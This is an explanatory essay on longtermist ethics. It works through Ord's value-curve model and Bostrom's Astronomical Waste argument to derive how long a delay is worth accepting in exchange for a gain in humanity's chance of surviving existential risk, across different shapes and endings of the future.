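# Does the value of the future depend mainly on its length or on its quality, and what follows for caution?

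## What is being compared when the length of the future is set against its quality?

Moral philosophers who study the value of the long-term future, a subject closely tied to economics, ask how much good or bad the coming centuries may hold and how much people alive today can change the total. Much of this work belongs to longtermism, roughly the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of the present. Familiar long-term thinking about climate change or poverty covers decades or perhaps a century. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) explain in *Essays on Longtermism* that longtermists also consider effects thousands or even millions of years away.

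Over such spans, a future can hold more value by lasting longer or by being better while it lasts. The distinction often doesn't matter, but it does when a society has to choose between reaching a better future quickly and reaching it safely.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that every year of delay in developing very advanced technology and settling the accessible universe is an extremely large loss, because a vast population of happy people could have been living in that year. But he concluded that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace, because the chance that settlement happens at all matters most.

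### The value curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Toby Ord represents length and quality separately on a graph. Time runs along the horizontal axis, starting today. The height of the curve at any point is the instantaneous value of humanity, v(t), which is the value humanity realises per year at that time. The height today is v_0. The curve ends when humanity's future ends, at a height of v_end, and the time from today until then is the duration, T. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, V.

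Suppose humanity realises 1 unit of value a year for the next 100 years, 4 units a year for the 200 years after that, and 1 unit a year for a last 100 years. The area is 100 + 800 + 100, or 1,000 units. Spread evenly over 400 years, that makes an average of 2.5 units a year. In general:

V = v_avg × T

The formula holds for a curve of any shape, because v_avg is the total divided by the duration. It therefore implies nothing about what the future will be like. We make such claims when we choose what to count as value and when we say how people's actions affect the curve.

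The height of the curve represents different things under different theories of value. For a classical utilitarian, it is all the happiness at a given time minus all the suffering. Other theories can use the same graph with a richer account of wellbeing, a penalty for inequality between people alive at the same time, or credit for art, knowledge or the natural environment. The curve can also fall below zero. Christian Tarsney of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute says the far future has vastly greater potential than the near future for disvalue as well as value. A long future in which the bad outweighs the good is worse than a short one.

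Ord posted the work as a preprint in July 2023, and Oxford University Press published it in *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025. He describes the chapter in *Summary thread* (2025), an online discussion of the book, and gives the same types of change to the curve and the same conclusions about them as in his account of the preprint.

### How long and how high

Ord cites several yardsticks for T. Humanity has already survived for about 300,000 years, and a typical species lasts roughly a million. Horseshoe crabs and nautiluses have survived unchanged for hundreds of millions of years. The Earth will remain habitable for about another billion years, and descendants who moved to younger or longer-lived stars could last at least a thousand times as long, or a trillion years. These figures span a factor of a million. They show how long humanity could last if nothing ended it early and are not forecasts.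 One of the futures Ord sketches ends in extinction within the next century.

The height of the curve is harder to pin down because it combines scale, the number of lives at a given time, with goodness, how well those lives go. Ord gives reasons to think that both could rise a great deal. The Milky Way has more than 100 billion planets, so a future civilisation could be enormously larger than today's. Societies could become fairer and contain much less of what is bad in life. And since people's best experiences are far better than their average ones, lives could go vastly better if more of their experiences were close to the best.

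The scale of a future and its goodness can vary separately. Compare a world of 10 billion people, each with a wellbeing of 8 units a year, with a world of 80 billion people who each have 1. Someone who adds up wellbeing across people puts both worlds at the same height on the value curve, 80 billion units a year. Someone who cares about average wellbeing rates the first world eight times higher. Scale and goodness also respond to different actions. Settling a second planet adds lives without making any existing life better, while a cure for a painful disease may improve lives without adding many. In ordinary speech, the "quality" of a future means its goodness, but a future may be high on the value curve simply because many people live in it. Ord leaves open how much an increase in scale is worth, noting much disagreement.

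### What the curve takes for granted

Adding up the area makes sense only if value is at least roughly a quantity. It also requires that every piece of value belong to some time, so that the total is the sum of what humanity realises at each time. Philosophers call this second condition separability across time.

Several theories of population ethics, the branch of ethics that deals with how many people should exist and how well off they should be, meet both conditions:

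- the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing
- the critical-level view, which counts a new life as an improvement only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold
- a version of the average view, which takes the average wellbeing at each moment and adds up those averages over time
- views on which each extra person alive at a given time adds less value than the one before
- some person-affecting views, which give weight to how actions affect people who exist or will exist anyway, and not to the creation of extra people.

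Other theories fail the second condition. One ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. A generation whose members each have a wellbeing of 5 lowers the overall average if everyone else in history averages 6, and raises it if everyone else averages 4. The generation's contribution depends on all the others, so its value has no fixed place on the curve. The same problem affects a theory on which extra people matter less the more people there have ever been.

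The assumptions already give length considerable weight. Ord also does not discount wellbeing merely because it comes later, so a future a thousand times as long, at the same average height, is a thousand times as good. Someone who thinks the millionth century adds less than the second has rejected one of these assumptions, and calculations that rely on it won't persuade them.

*Incommensurability and intransitivity in longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the first assumption too. It objects that Ord's argument presupposes a single metric for all futures, when people may hold several values, such as justice, dignity and survival, that cannot be measured on one scale. Ord says the curve covers only considerations of value. If morality also includes rules that nobody may break, or personal freedoms that matter for their own sake, a person has to weigh those separately.

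### Why neither factor is the main one

A future of 100 years with an average value of 2 units a year has a total value of 200 units. Doubling either the length or the average, with the other held fixed, raises the total to 400, and doubling both raises it to 800. Because the total is the length multiplied by the average, it doesn't depend mainly on either one, just as the area of a rectangular field doesn't depend mainly on its length or its width.

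The size of the numbers does not show whether length or quality matters more either. T may be a million while v_avg is 3, but T is in years and v_avg is in units of value. The same duration is 10,000 when measured in centuries.

A common benchmark removes the units. Ord compares the whole future with the present century and finds that it is more valuable by a factor of roughly

(v_avg / v_0) × (T / 100)

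The first part is how much better an average future century is than this one, and the second is how many centuries there are. Ord thinks that each could quite possibly be a billion or more, so the whole future might be worth over a billion billion times as much as the next hundred years. Measured in centuries, a future that lasts a million years at three times today's quality gets a factor of 10,000 from length and a factor of 3 from quality. But this comparison depends on the choice of unit. If the unit is instead the 300,000 years that humanity has already survived, length contributes a factor of only about 3.3, nearly the same as quality.

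Ord considers length the more widely accepted reason for thinking that the future matters, and it is enough by itself to support a focus on the long term, so he would leave height out of the most persuasive case for longtermism. This makes length the safer premise in an argument, but it doesn't show that length contributes more than height to the future's value.

Changing the length of the future can also change its average quality. If a future of 100 years at 2 units a year gains a second century at 1 unit a year, its length doubles but its total rises only from 200 to 300, because the average falls to 1.5. The effect on the total depends on exactly what someone changes, so the question of whether value depends mainly on length or on quality can have an answer for a particular choice, but not for the future as a whole.

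### Three ways to change the curve

People can try to change the curve by acting sooner or later (delay), more or less safely (a reduction in existential risk), or in ways that make the future better at every point (enhancement).

A delay shifts the rest of the curve to the right. In a one-year delay, humanity spends an extra year at about today's level of value and reaches every later stage of its development a year later. Ord treats delay as the reverse of an advancement, which Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) describes as a burst of faster progress that leaves all forms of progress a year ahead of where they would have been. The shift from a delay stays the same size forever, whereas permanently slower progress, which Ord calls a slow-down, would leave humanity further and further behind its original schedule.

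Delay in this sense is an idealisation. Real policies slow some kinds of progress more than others, and the mix can itself affect safety. Ord suggests, for instance, that faster progress in defensive technologies or in collective wisdom may reduce risk. The idealisation lets us count what is lost through delay separately from any safety gained.

Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Ord's examples include asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, engineered pandemics and climate change. Reducing the risk of extinction is partly a matter of length, since extinction cuts T short. An unrecoverable collapse might leave T long but v_avg permanently low. In either case most of the area under the curve is lost, so a society that lowers existential risk raises its chance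 of keeping the whole area, including its height.

Ord's simple model puts the danger at the present moment and treats the future after a catastrophe as worth nothing. If somebody raises humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent, the expected value of the future (its value weighted by the chance of getting it) grows by a factor of 81/80, so the proportional gain in survival, q, is 1.25 per cent. Treating the value left after a catastrophe as zero makes little difference if that value is small. If a tenth of the future's value, V, survived, the benefit of reducing the risk would be 10 per cent smaller. The approximation fails for a catastrophe that leaves a long future with more bad in it than good.

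An enhancement multiplies the height of the whole curve, for example by making every moment of the future 1 per cent more valuable. Better health, fairer institutions or a sounder moral understanding could have this effect, and so could a larger population on theories that give weight to scale. But a true enhancement must be an improvement that would otherwise never have come, and this condition is hard to meet. If later generations would have made the same improvement anyway, the benefit lasts only until then. Ord thinks the best candidates are cases of lock-in, where the values that guide humanity become fixed and an earlier improvement in them lasts. Reductions in existential risk meet the condition more easily, because the loss they prevent is irreversible by definition.

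An invented case shows how differently the three respond to length and height. Value today is 1 unit a year, and humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving its present dangers. If it does, value climbs almost at once to 10 units a year and stays there until a fixed date 1,000 years from now. Delaying that climb by ten years replaces ten years at 10 units with ten years at 1 unit. This loses 90 units if humanity survives, so the expected loss is 72 units.

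| Change | Expected effect | If the future is twice as long | If the later level is twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year delay | −72 | −72 | −152 |
| Survival chance up from 80 to 81 per cent | +100 | +200 | +200 |
| Every future year 1.25 per cent better | +100 | +200 | +200 |

The pattern agrees with Ord's general results. With a fixed end date, the value lost to a delay grows with the gap between the final level of value and today's, but does not depend on how long the future lasts. The benefits of enhancement and of risk reduction grow with both the future's average level of value and its duration. If a cautious society accepts a delay to raise its chance of survival, a longer future therefore increases what it gains without increasing what it loses, while a higher level of value increases both.

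## Why does the goodness of the future cancel out of the Astronomical Waste argument?

Bostrom begins by arguing for haste, although he eventually concludes the opposite. Stars burn whether or not anyone lives around them, using up energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives. A civilisation that reaches them a century late doesn't get an extra century at the end, so the people who could have lived during the delay never exist.

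### From haste to safety

To estimate how many lives humanity loses by waiting, Bostrom considers the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that contains our own. He estimates that it has roughly 10^13 (ten trillion) stars. If an average star could sustain 10 billion biological humans, 10^23 people could live there at once. If each life lasts about a century, humanity loses over 10^13 potential lives for every second of delay.

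In his other estimate, Bostrom assumes that computers could run human minds. He relies only on technologies that researchers had at least outlined by 2003, and supposes that a computer powered by a single star could perform 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs roughly 10^17 or fewer. The supercluster could then run about 10^38 minds at once, and every second of delay would mean about 10^29 fewer lives. He also mentions an even higher estimate, based on the rate at which entropy increases, but thinks it is too generous because no known technology could come close to using all the energy it counts.

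Bostrom says that, on either estimate, speed may at first seem to a utilitarian to matter more than almost anything else. Bringing settlement forward by one second would add at least ten trillion lives, and few other philanthropic causes would seem able to match that.

But humanity might never settle the supercluster. An existential catastrophe would prevent every life that settlement could have made possible, whenever it was due to begin. People today could realistically change the date of settlement by years or decades, which is a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last. Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He says utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

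He states the 10 million years without showing a calculation, but it can be derived from his own figures. On the biological estimate, waiting loses 10^13 lives a second. A billion years contain about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so a billion years of settlement would hold about 3 × 10^29 lives. If humanity is very likely to survive anyway, one more percentage point of survival adds about 3 × 10^27 lives in expectation. Waiting would take 3 × 10^14 seconds, or 10 million years, to lose that many.

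The simulated estimate multiplies each of these numbers of lives by 10^16. A billion years would hold 3 × 10^45 lives, one more percentage point of survival would add 3 × 10^43, and each second of delay would lose 10^29. The extra percentage point would therefore still offset a delay of 3 × 10^14 seconds.

### Deriving the break-even delay

Bostrom compared speed with safety in words, and Ord developed the formal framework. Ord credits Bostrom with a similar approach and notes that Owen Cotton-Barratt used a very similar model in 2015 to study how social movements grow. Ord's results for advancement and risk reduction are enough to calculate the longest delay worth accepting for a given increase in the chance of survival.

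Suppose that the future ends on a fixed date and that a society delays its development by d years. It spends d extra years at today's level, v_0, and the end then comes before it can live through the last d years of its development. If the level near the end is v_end, the society gains v_0 × d and loses v_end × d:

cost of delay ≈ (v_end − v_0) × d

Everything between these two slices is the same in both futures, except that it happens later in one of them, so the loss doesn't depend on the shape of the curve in between or on how long the middle part lasts.

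Ord treats each slice as a rectangle, which is only approximately right if the level of value is changing. He calculates that if the level changes by less than 5 per cent a year, the rectangles are accurate to within 5 per cent for a shift of up to a year. For a delay of millions of years, we have to assume that the level stays about the same throughout the final few million years.

Ord also points out that Bostrom had a slightly different shift in mind. Faster development would bring forward humanity's climb to its full scale, but it wouldn't change when the stars later burn out. The value lost to delay then depends on the level of value at the point when the shift stops making a difference, which could be much higher than the level at the end. For a civilisation that stays at a steady level for nearly all its future, there is little difference between the two.

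Now suppose that the society's caution raises its chance of survival by a proportion q. Its expected future becomes more valuable by the same proportion:

value of the survival gain = q × v_avg × T

The society loses by the delay only if it survives, so we should multiply the cost of delay by the chance of survival. The same goes for the gain, because q is a proportion of that chance. The chance of survival therefore drops out when we set the cost equal to the gain, and we get:

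break-even delay = q × T × v_avg / (v_end − v_0)

On a plateau, where the future soon reaches a high level and stays there, v_avg is almost the same as v_end. Dividing the top and bottom by v_end gives a simpler formula:

break-even delay = q × T / (1 − v_0 / v_end)

The break-even delay is proportional to the duration of the future, T. The quality of the future affects the delay only through v_0 / v_end, today's level of value as a share of the later level. If the future is far better than the present, that share is close to zero and the delay is close to q × T. With a 1 per cent gain in survival (q) and a future of a billion years, this is 10 million years, as Bostrom said.

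In the earlier invented case, with 1,000 years at ten times today's level and a q of 1.25 per cent, the formula gives 12.5 / 0.9, or about 13.9 years. The ten-year delay is therefore worth accepting.

### Percentage points and proportions

Bostrom measures the reduction in risk in percentage points, but q in the formula is the proportional gain in the chance of survival. The two are nearly the same when survival is almost certain, since a rise from 98 to 99 per cent is a proportional gain of 1.02 per cent. A rise from 50 to 51 per cent is a gain of 2 per cent, and one from 10 to 11 per cent is a gain of 10 per cent. For a far better future lasting a billion years, the break-even delays for these three gains are 10.2 million, 20 million and 100 million years.

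In all these cases, an extra percentage point of survival probability adds an expected value of a hundredth of the value of the future, but the expected loss from waiting differs. A society with a 10 per cent chance of survival will probably never reach the years it would lose to a delay, so it risks less by waiting than a society that is almost sure to survive.

The formula slightly overstates these delays. If caution works, the society is more likely to survive, and so more likely to lose time to the delay. Replacing q with q / (1 + q) accounts for this. The correction is tiny for a gain of 1 per cent, but for the rise from 10 to 11 per cent it lowers the break-even delay from 100 million to about 91 million years. It is essential for very large gains. If a society could double its chance of survival, the simple formula would give a break-even delay as long as the whole future, leaving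 no time for the better level, while the corrected formula gives a delay of half the future.

With the correction, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least 1 per cent of T on a plateau, whatever the chance was before. Bostrom's "over 10 million years" is therefore a minimum for a future of a billion years, and he says that galaxies last for billions of years.

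### Changing quality and length separately

The two tables below apply the simple formula to invented futures that each reach a plateau almost at once. The figures are illustrative and do not appear in Bostrom or Ord. The unit of value is one year at today's level, and the proportional gain in survival is 1 per cent throughout.

In the first table the future always lasts a billion years, so q × T is 10 million years.

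| Later level compared with today's | Value of the survival gain | Cost of each year of delay | Break-even delay | Multiple of q × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as high | 20 million | 1 | 20 million years | 2 |
| 10 times as high | 100 million | 9 | 11.1 million years | 1.11 |
| A million times as high | 10 trillion | 999,999 | 10 million years | 1.00 |

Safety is worth 500,000 times as much in the last row as in the first, but the longest acceptable delay is half as long. The loss from delay grows slightly faster than the value of safety, because doubling the later level more than doubles the gap between it and today's level. If anything, people who expect a better future should accept slightly less delay for the same proportional gain.

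In the second table the later level is always a million times today's, and only the duration changes.

| Duration of the future | Value of the survival gain | Cost of each year of delay | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 10 million | 999,999 | 10 years |
| 1 million years | 10 billion | 999,999 | 10,000 years |
| 1 billion years | 10 trillion | 999,999 | 10 million years |

In this argument, the acceptable delay grows in proportion to the future's length. Even a magnificent future of 1,000 years would justify a delay of only ten years in return for a 1 per cent gain in the chance of survival. Bostrom's figure of 10 million years comes from his premise that galaxies last for billions of years. Someone who accepts his population estimates but expects humanity to last only a few thousand years should reject that figure.

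The population estimates make almost no difference to the break-even delay. Bostrom's two figures for lives lost per second differ by a factor of 10^16, partly because of rounding, while the populations behind them differ by a factor of 10^15. The smaller population is 10^23 people, compared with about six billion alive when he wrote. If each life is equally good and settlement happens at once, today's level is 6 × 10^−14 of the later level, which makes the break-even delay about 19 seconds longer than 10 million years. Switching to the larger population, of simulated minds, only removes those 19 seconds.

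### Why a delay costs only a slice

If value per year is on a plateau, a delay removes some years from the end of the future, while a catastrophe removes all of it. Doubling the value of every year doubles both losses, so the delay still removes the same share of the future's value, and that share changes only if the future's length changes.

The rate of pay cancels out in the same way when someone decides whether to delay a job for more training. Suppose that someone with no other income has applied for a job that would last until a fixed retirement date 40 years, or 480 months, away. Starting a month late would cost her one month's pay out of 480. If more training would raise her chance of getting the job from 50 to 51 per cent, her expected pay would rise by 2 per cent. The training would therefore be worth a delay of up to about nine months, whether the job pays £2,000 a month or £200,000.

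The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste* (2023) gives a physical version of the argument, credited to Paul Christiano. The universe has existed for roughly 10 billion years, so we shouldn't expect its resources to lose much more than one part in 10 billion of their value each year, or about a billionth over a decade. A 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe in the same decade means an expected loss of a thousandth of all attainable value, which is a million times as much. The argument works if the resources run down slowly, at a rate that doesn't depend on when humanity starts to use them, even without a sudden end on a fixed date.

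The case for safety over speed therefore requires weaker ethical assumptions than the case for haste. Bostrom's argument that one second of delay is a terrible loss relies on enormous numbers of valuable lives. He notes that this conclusion holds even if relationships, character or beauty have value, as long as a person's welfare doesn't count for less because many other happy people exist. He then relaxes this condition, requiring only that some significant part of what is good adds up across people.

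We can relax this assumption much further when comparing safety with speed. Suppose that extra people alive at the same time add less and less value, so that a settled supercluster is only ten times as good as the world today. The loss from a second's delay is then no longer astronomical, but the first table shows that the break-even delay rises only from 10 million to 11.1 million years. If a richer theory of wellbeing triples the value of every life, present and future, the break-even delay doesn't change.

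### Advancing progress or reducing risk

Ord asks when it would be better to advance progress than to reduce existential risk. On a plateau, advancing progress is better roughly when the length of the advancement, as a share of humanity's future, exceeds the proportional gain in the chance of survival. If humanity would last a million years, like a typical species, advancing all progress by one year is about as valuable as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving near-term risks.

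The improvement in survival seems much more achievable to Ord. Advancing all of civilisation by a year might take about a year's effort by everyone alive, and even someone with an unusually good opportunity might advance progress by only days. If the future lasts a million years, advancing progress by one day is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by three in a billion. A small group could plausibly achieve more than this by working on risk, but that is a judgement about what people can do and doesn't follow from the formula.

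Bostrom puts the conclusion more strongly, saying that even the slightest effect of our actions on the probability of eventual settlement will outweigh their effect on its date. Taken literally, that is too strong. A year's delay loses about a billionth of a billion-year future, so a proportional gain in the probability of survival of less than one in a billion would not make up for it. For a future of 1,000 years, the threshold is one in a thousand, which is not negligible.

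The same action often affects both speed and safety. The Forum's page says that new technologies pose most of the existential risk, so people who accelerate technology will also change that risk. Suppose that faster development brings a billion-year future forward by one year but lowers the chance of survival by one part in a million. The loss is then about 1,000 times the gain. If faster development instead made humanity safer by a similar amount, the same calculation would give a reason to speed up. In both cases, the effect on survival matters far more than the extra year.

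### Safety compared with other lasting improvements

In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) finds Bostrom's case that safety matters more than speed somewhat plausible, but he objects to the further step of ranking reducing existential risk above every other way of influencing the far future. A society's norms, values and political systems may also depend on what people do now and may be hard to change later. Beckstead calls such lasting effects trajectory changes, and he regards preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme example.

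The algebra supports his objection. An enhancement that makes every future year 1 per cent better is worth exactly as much as a 1 per cent proportional increase in the chance of survival. Here the length of the future cancels along with its goodness, so only the two percentages matter. A future of a billion years gives safety a huge advantage over speed, but none over a permanent improvement. Beckstead agrees that preventing extinction would be better than improving social norms in a way that makes the future a millionth better. He adds that the bigger problem isn't always the better one to work on, because it also matters how much effort is already going into each and how much difference more effort would make.

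In a reply that Beckstead published with his post, Bostrom said that the concept of existential catastrophe already covers many trajectory changes, since it includes humanity getting stuck forever in a state radically worse than it could have reached. He thought the concept most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad. If they vary continuously between these extremes, we need a more complicated calculation. Bostrom also mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time, in which case smaller improvements made today would eventually stop mattering. Beckstead answered that we would have to be highly confident of this before the argument could justify putting existential risk first.

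*Beyond Existential Risk*, a later article from Forethought, extends the objection by arguing that many interventions rival existential risk reduction in expected value, even for people who accept a strong form of longtermism. These objections don't restore the case for haste, because a pure advancement still gains only a small part of the future.

### What does not cancel

The size of the future's value cancels almost completely, but it still matters whether that value is positive or negative. Suppose today's level is 1 unit a year and the later level is −9 units a year for 1,000 years, because the bad will far outweigh the good. A 1 per cent gain in survival then lowers total value by 90 units. Each year of delay raises it by 10 units, since the society spends that year at 1 instead of −9. The formula still gives a positive answer, 9 years, but this is now the shortest delay that would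 make up for the harm from the higher chance of survival.

Bostrom rules such cases out by assuming that future lives would be worthwhile. He calls this a weak assumption, because people commonly think that most lives today are worth living, and because a civilisation advanced enough to settle the supercluster could probably give its members at least minimally good conditions. The second reason is less convincing, since a civilisation able to provide good conditions may not choose to provide them for everyone. But the argument for caution requires only that the future be good on balance, so it allows for many lives that go badly.

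Quality also matters when the future is only slightly better than the present. If later years are 1 per cent better than this one, a year's delay loses only a hundredth of the value of a year at today's level. The simple formula then gives a break-even delay of 101 × q × T. For a 1 per cent gain in survival, that is slightly longer than the future, and the corrected formula gives exactly the length of the future. The society could stay at today's level until the end without losing anything in expectation, because the higher chance of survival would make up for the improvement it gave up.

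Someone might expect such a future because they care only about average wellbeing at each time and think people are already about as well off as they ever will be. For them, delay loses almost no value. If they expect later people to be worse off than people today, though still with lives worth living, delay is an improvement even if it doesn't make the future safer.

The break-even delay also depends on whether value reaches a plateau. If value is still growing when the future ends, its average level is below its final level, which lowers v_avg / (v_end − v_0) and shortens the delay.

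## Does the result depend on how the future grows and how it ends?

On a plateau, a 1 per cent gain in the chance of survival is worth a delay of about 1 per cent of the future. The same formula, q × T × v_avg / (v_end − v_0), applies to futures with other shapes. If today's level is negligible beside the final one, it reduces to q × V / v_end, where V / v_end is the number of years at the final level that would add up to the future's total value. A plateau of a million years is worth a million such years. A future of the same length that is still improving when it ends is worth fewer, because most of its years are less valuable than its last ones. It therefore justifies a shorter delay, since a delay removes those last years.

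### Growth through space

Ord suggests that physical limits might make value grow with the cube of time. A civilisation that spreads in all directions at a steady speed fills a sphere, and the number of stars inside grows with the cube of the radius. If v(t) is proportional to t³, the average level over the whole future is a quarter of the final level, so:

break-even delay = q × T / 4

For a billion-year future and a 1 per cent gain in survival, this makes the acceptable delay 2.5 million years instead of 10 million. Doubling the length of the future still doubles the acceptable delay.

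Cubic growth requires every settled place to keep producing value, for example because people still live there on the light of its star. Ord points out that each place might instead have a fixed supply of materials or energy. If settlers use this up soon after arriving, value comes only from the expanding edge of the civilisation. The edge grows with the square of time, and the break-even delay is q × T / 3.

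Neither kind of growth can continue forever, because the expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies anyone can reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that travellers moving at a constant fraction of the speed of light would reach half of the galaxies open to them within 30 billion years and 99 per cent within 100 billion. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years. A civilisation that lasted as long as those stars would spend most of its history with nearly all the galaxies it would ever have. Dividing by four would then understate the acceptable delay.

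### Exponential growth until the end

Suppose instead that value grows at a steady rate g until the future ends. The total value is then (v_end − v_0) / g. The gap between the final level and today's level also appears in the cost of delay, so it cancels:

break-even delay = q / g

The formula no longer depends on the length of the future. If value grows by 2 per cent a year, a 1 per cent gain in the chance of survival justifies a delay of up to half a year, whether the future lasts a thousand years or a billion.

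This happens because a one-year delay makes every later year about 2 per cent worse. Ord notes that on an exponential curve an advancement acts like an enhancement, and a delay does the opposite. A society therefore loses about 2 per cent of the future's value for each year it waits. To justify a ten-year delay, it would have to raise its chance of survival by about 22 per cent, for example from 70 to 85 per cent.

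Exponential growth also puts nearly all of the value in the final stretch. If value grows at 2 per cent a year, the whole future is worth about as much as 50 years at its final level. The last 50 years hold about 63 per cent of the total, and the last 230 years hold 99 per cent. More centuries of growth make this final stretch later and richer but don't lengthen it.

If value grew like this, the case for long delays would fail. But growth of 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years multiplies value by about 10^86. Ord's estimates of available power show how hard that would be. Humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts, and all the stars in the part of the universe it could ever affect give out about 4 × 10^46 watts, or about 3 × 10^33 times as much. If power use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would reach that limit in about 3,900 years, when even light sent out today would have travelled only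 3,900 light years. Even with all that power, people would have to get about 3 × 10^52 times as much value from each watt as they do now to multiply value by 10^86.

Matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, whereas stars radiate less than 0.1 per cent of theirs. But even a hundredfold increase in energy would support only about 230 more years of growth at 2 per cent a year.

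Value could grow faster than energy use for a while, since people may learn to live much better on the same power, but a factor of 10^52 is hard to take seriously. Ord doubts that intrinsic value will grow exponentially over very long periods, even though the economy has done so in recent centuries. He isn't sure that intrinsic value has grown exponentially in the past either. It probably has on theories that make value proportional to population, but probably hasn't on most others.

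The q / g formula is therefore most useful for short futures. Someone who expects 500 years of steady growth and then extinction should accept only half a year's delay for a 1 per cent gain in the chance of survival, while someone who expects a plateau of the same length should accept a delay of five years.

### Growth followed by a plateau

Growth that stops before the end makes length important again. Suppose that value grows at rate g and then stays at its highest level for P years. If that level is far above today's:

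break-even delay = q × (1/g + P)

At 2 per cent growth, 1/g is 50 years. A plateau of only 50 years doubles the acceptable delay, from half a year to a year. If the plateau lasts a million years, the 50 years from the growth period hardly matter, however much growth there was.

The table compares several shapes. It assumes a 1 per cent gain in survival and a final level far above today's.

| Shape of the future | Formula | Future of 1,000 years | Future of a billion years |
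|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau almost from the start | q × T | 10 years | 10 million years |
| Growth with the square of time | q × T / 3 | 3.3 years | 3.3 million years |
| Growth with the cube of time | q × T / 4 | 2.5 years | 2.5 million years |
| 2 per cent growth for 500 years, then a plateau | q × (T − 450) | 5.5 years | 10 million years |
| 2 per cent growth until the end | q / g | 6 months | 6 months |

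Length and delay are linked in every row except the last, whose billion-year entry describes growth that nobody could sustain. Among the other shapes, the answers for a billion years differ by a factor of four at most, while going from a thousand years to a billion changes the answer by a factor of about a million.

### A high, narrow peak

The break-even delay can be short even for a very long future if much of that future's value depends on a brief period. Ord finds that advancing progress could rival reducing existential risk if it brought humanity sooner to the top of a very high but brief peak in value, and events then returned to their original schedule.

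Suppose the future lasts a million years and produces 10 units of value a year, except for one century that produces 100,000 units a year. Today's level is 1 unit a year. The total is roughly 20 million units, about half of it from that century, so a 1 per cent gain in survival is worth 200,000 units. Suppose also that the exceptional century depends on an outside opportunity that closes on a fixed date. Each year of delay then loses almost 100,000 units, so a delay of about two years cancels out the gain in survival.

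The result depends on the outside deadline. If the century comes later but lasts just as long, each year of delay removes an ordinary year from the end of the future, for a net loss of 9 units, and the break-even delay is about 22,000 years.

Anyone arguing for haste would therefore have to identify an opportunity that is brief, enormously valuable and about to close whatever people do. Ord's example of a schedule set by outside events is the slow fading of the stars. That takes far longer than a century, so if a civilisation flourished until the stars faded, its peak would last a very long time and it would lose little by reaching it late.

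### When the end moves too

In the calculations so far, the future ends on a fixed date. In his Forethought essay on advancing progress, Ord argues that the value of faster progress depends on this assumption. One of his examples of a fixed end is the Sun burning out, which will happen at the same time however fast humanity develops. For an end whose date can change, he imagines humanity going extinct soon after discovering a technology like nuclear weapons but more destructive and easier to obtain. Faster progress would make both the discovery and the extinction happen sooner.

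In the earlier invented case, where value soon rises from 1 unit a year to 10, a ten-year delay loses 90 units if the future ends on a fixed date. If a fatal discovery ends it instead, the delay also postpones the discovery by ten years. People still get all the better years they would have had, plus ten extra years at today's level, so the delay adds 10 units.

So with a moving end, a delay of d years adds about v_0 × d in value and takes nothing away. As long as life today is worth having, a pure delay is worthwhile even if it doesn't improve safety, ignoring any risk during the delay. Advancing progress by a year has the opposite effect, because it removes a year at today's level without replacing it. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer.

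Ord says he isn't arguing against progress. He objects that its advocates rely on historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives, which cannot show whether progress will also bring humanity's end closer. Economic models often assume that progress continues for ever, and this assumption hides the problem. Each year can then borrow improvements from the next without the debt ever falling due, which reminds Ord of a Ponzi scheme.

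Ord also considers the reply that progress could lengthen the future by protecting people against natural disasters. He would welcome such an argument, but he sees little natural extinction risk for progress to remove, and progress seems to be creating larger risks. Saying that only some kinds of progress are dangerous doesn't help much either, because if advancing everything together would be bad and advancing some parts would be good, advancing the remaining parts would be even worse. He thinks this could mean favouring moral and institutional progress and perhaps even delaying some technology.

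Taken literally, the moving-end model has the odd implication that a society can add value by waiting for ever, because only development can end its future. In reality there is always a fixed end further out. Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that no civilisation can last for ever in a universe dominated by a cosmological constant, a steady energy of empty space that accelerates cosmic expansion. They add that the death of the stars may be a more pressing problem. Delay loses no value until it pushes the moving end up against one of these outer limits. A civilisation that would otherwise destroy itself in 1,000 years, on a planet that stays habitable for a billion, could delay for a very long time before that happens.

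### If nobody knows which kind of end is coming

Ord does not try to decide which kind of end is more likely. Suppose that the end moves with development with probability e and is otherwise fixed, and that the future would be equally long and good in both cases. Each year of delay gains a year at today's level for certain and loses a year at the final level with probability 1 − e. The break-even delay is therefore:

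q × T × v_avg / ((1 − e) × v_end − v_0)

On a plateau far above today's level, the break-even delay is about q × T / (1 − e), where e is the chance of a moving end. A 50 per cent chance doubles the break-even delay, and a 90 per cent chance multiplies it by ten. In the invented case, where later years are only ten times as good as today's, a 50 per cent chance raises it from 13.9 years to about 31. With a 90 per cent chance, delay does not reduce expected value.

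The same formula applies when the end moves by less than the length of the delay. If each year of delay postpones the end by half a year, the society loses half a year at the final level for each year it waits. The expected loss is the same when the end is equally likely to stay fixed or to move by the full delay.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal lengths. Suppose there is an even chance of a fixed end in a billion years and a moving end in a million, with the same level of value in both. A 1 per cent gain in survival then justifies a delay of about 10 million years, almost the same as if the fixed end were certain. The possibility of the shorter future reduces the expected loss from delay, but it also halves the expected value of surviving, and the two effects nearly cancel.

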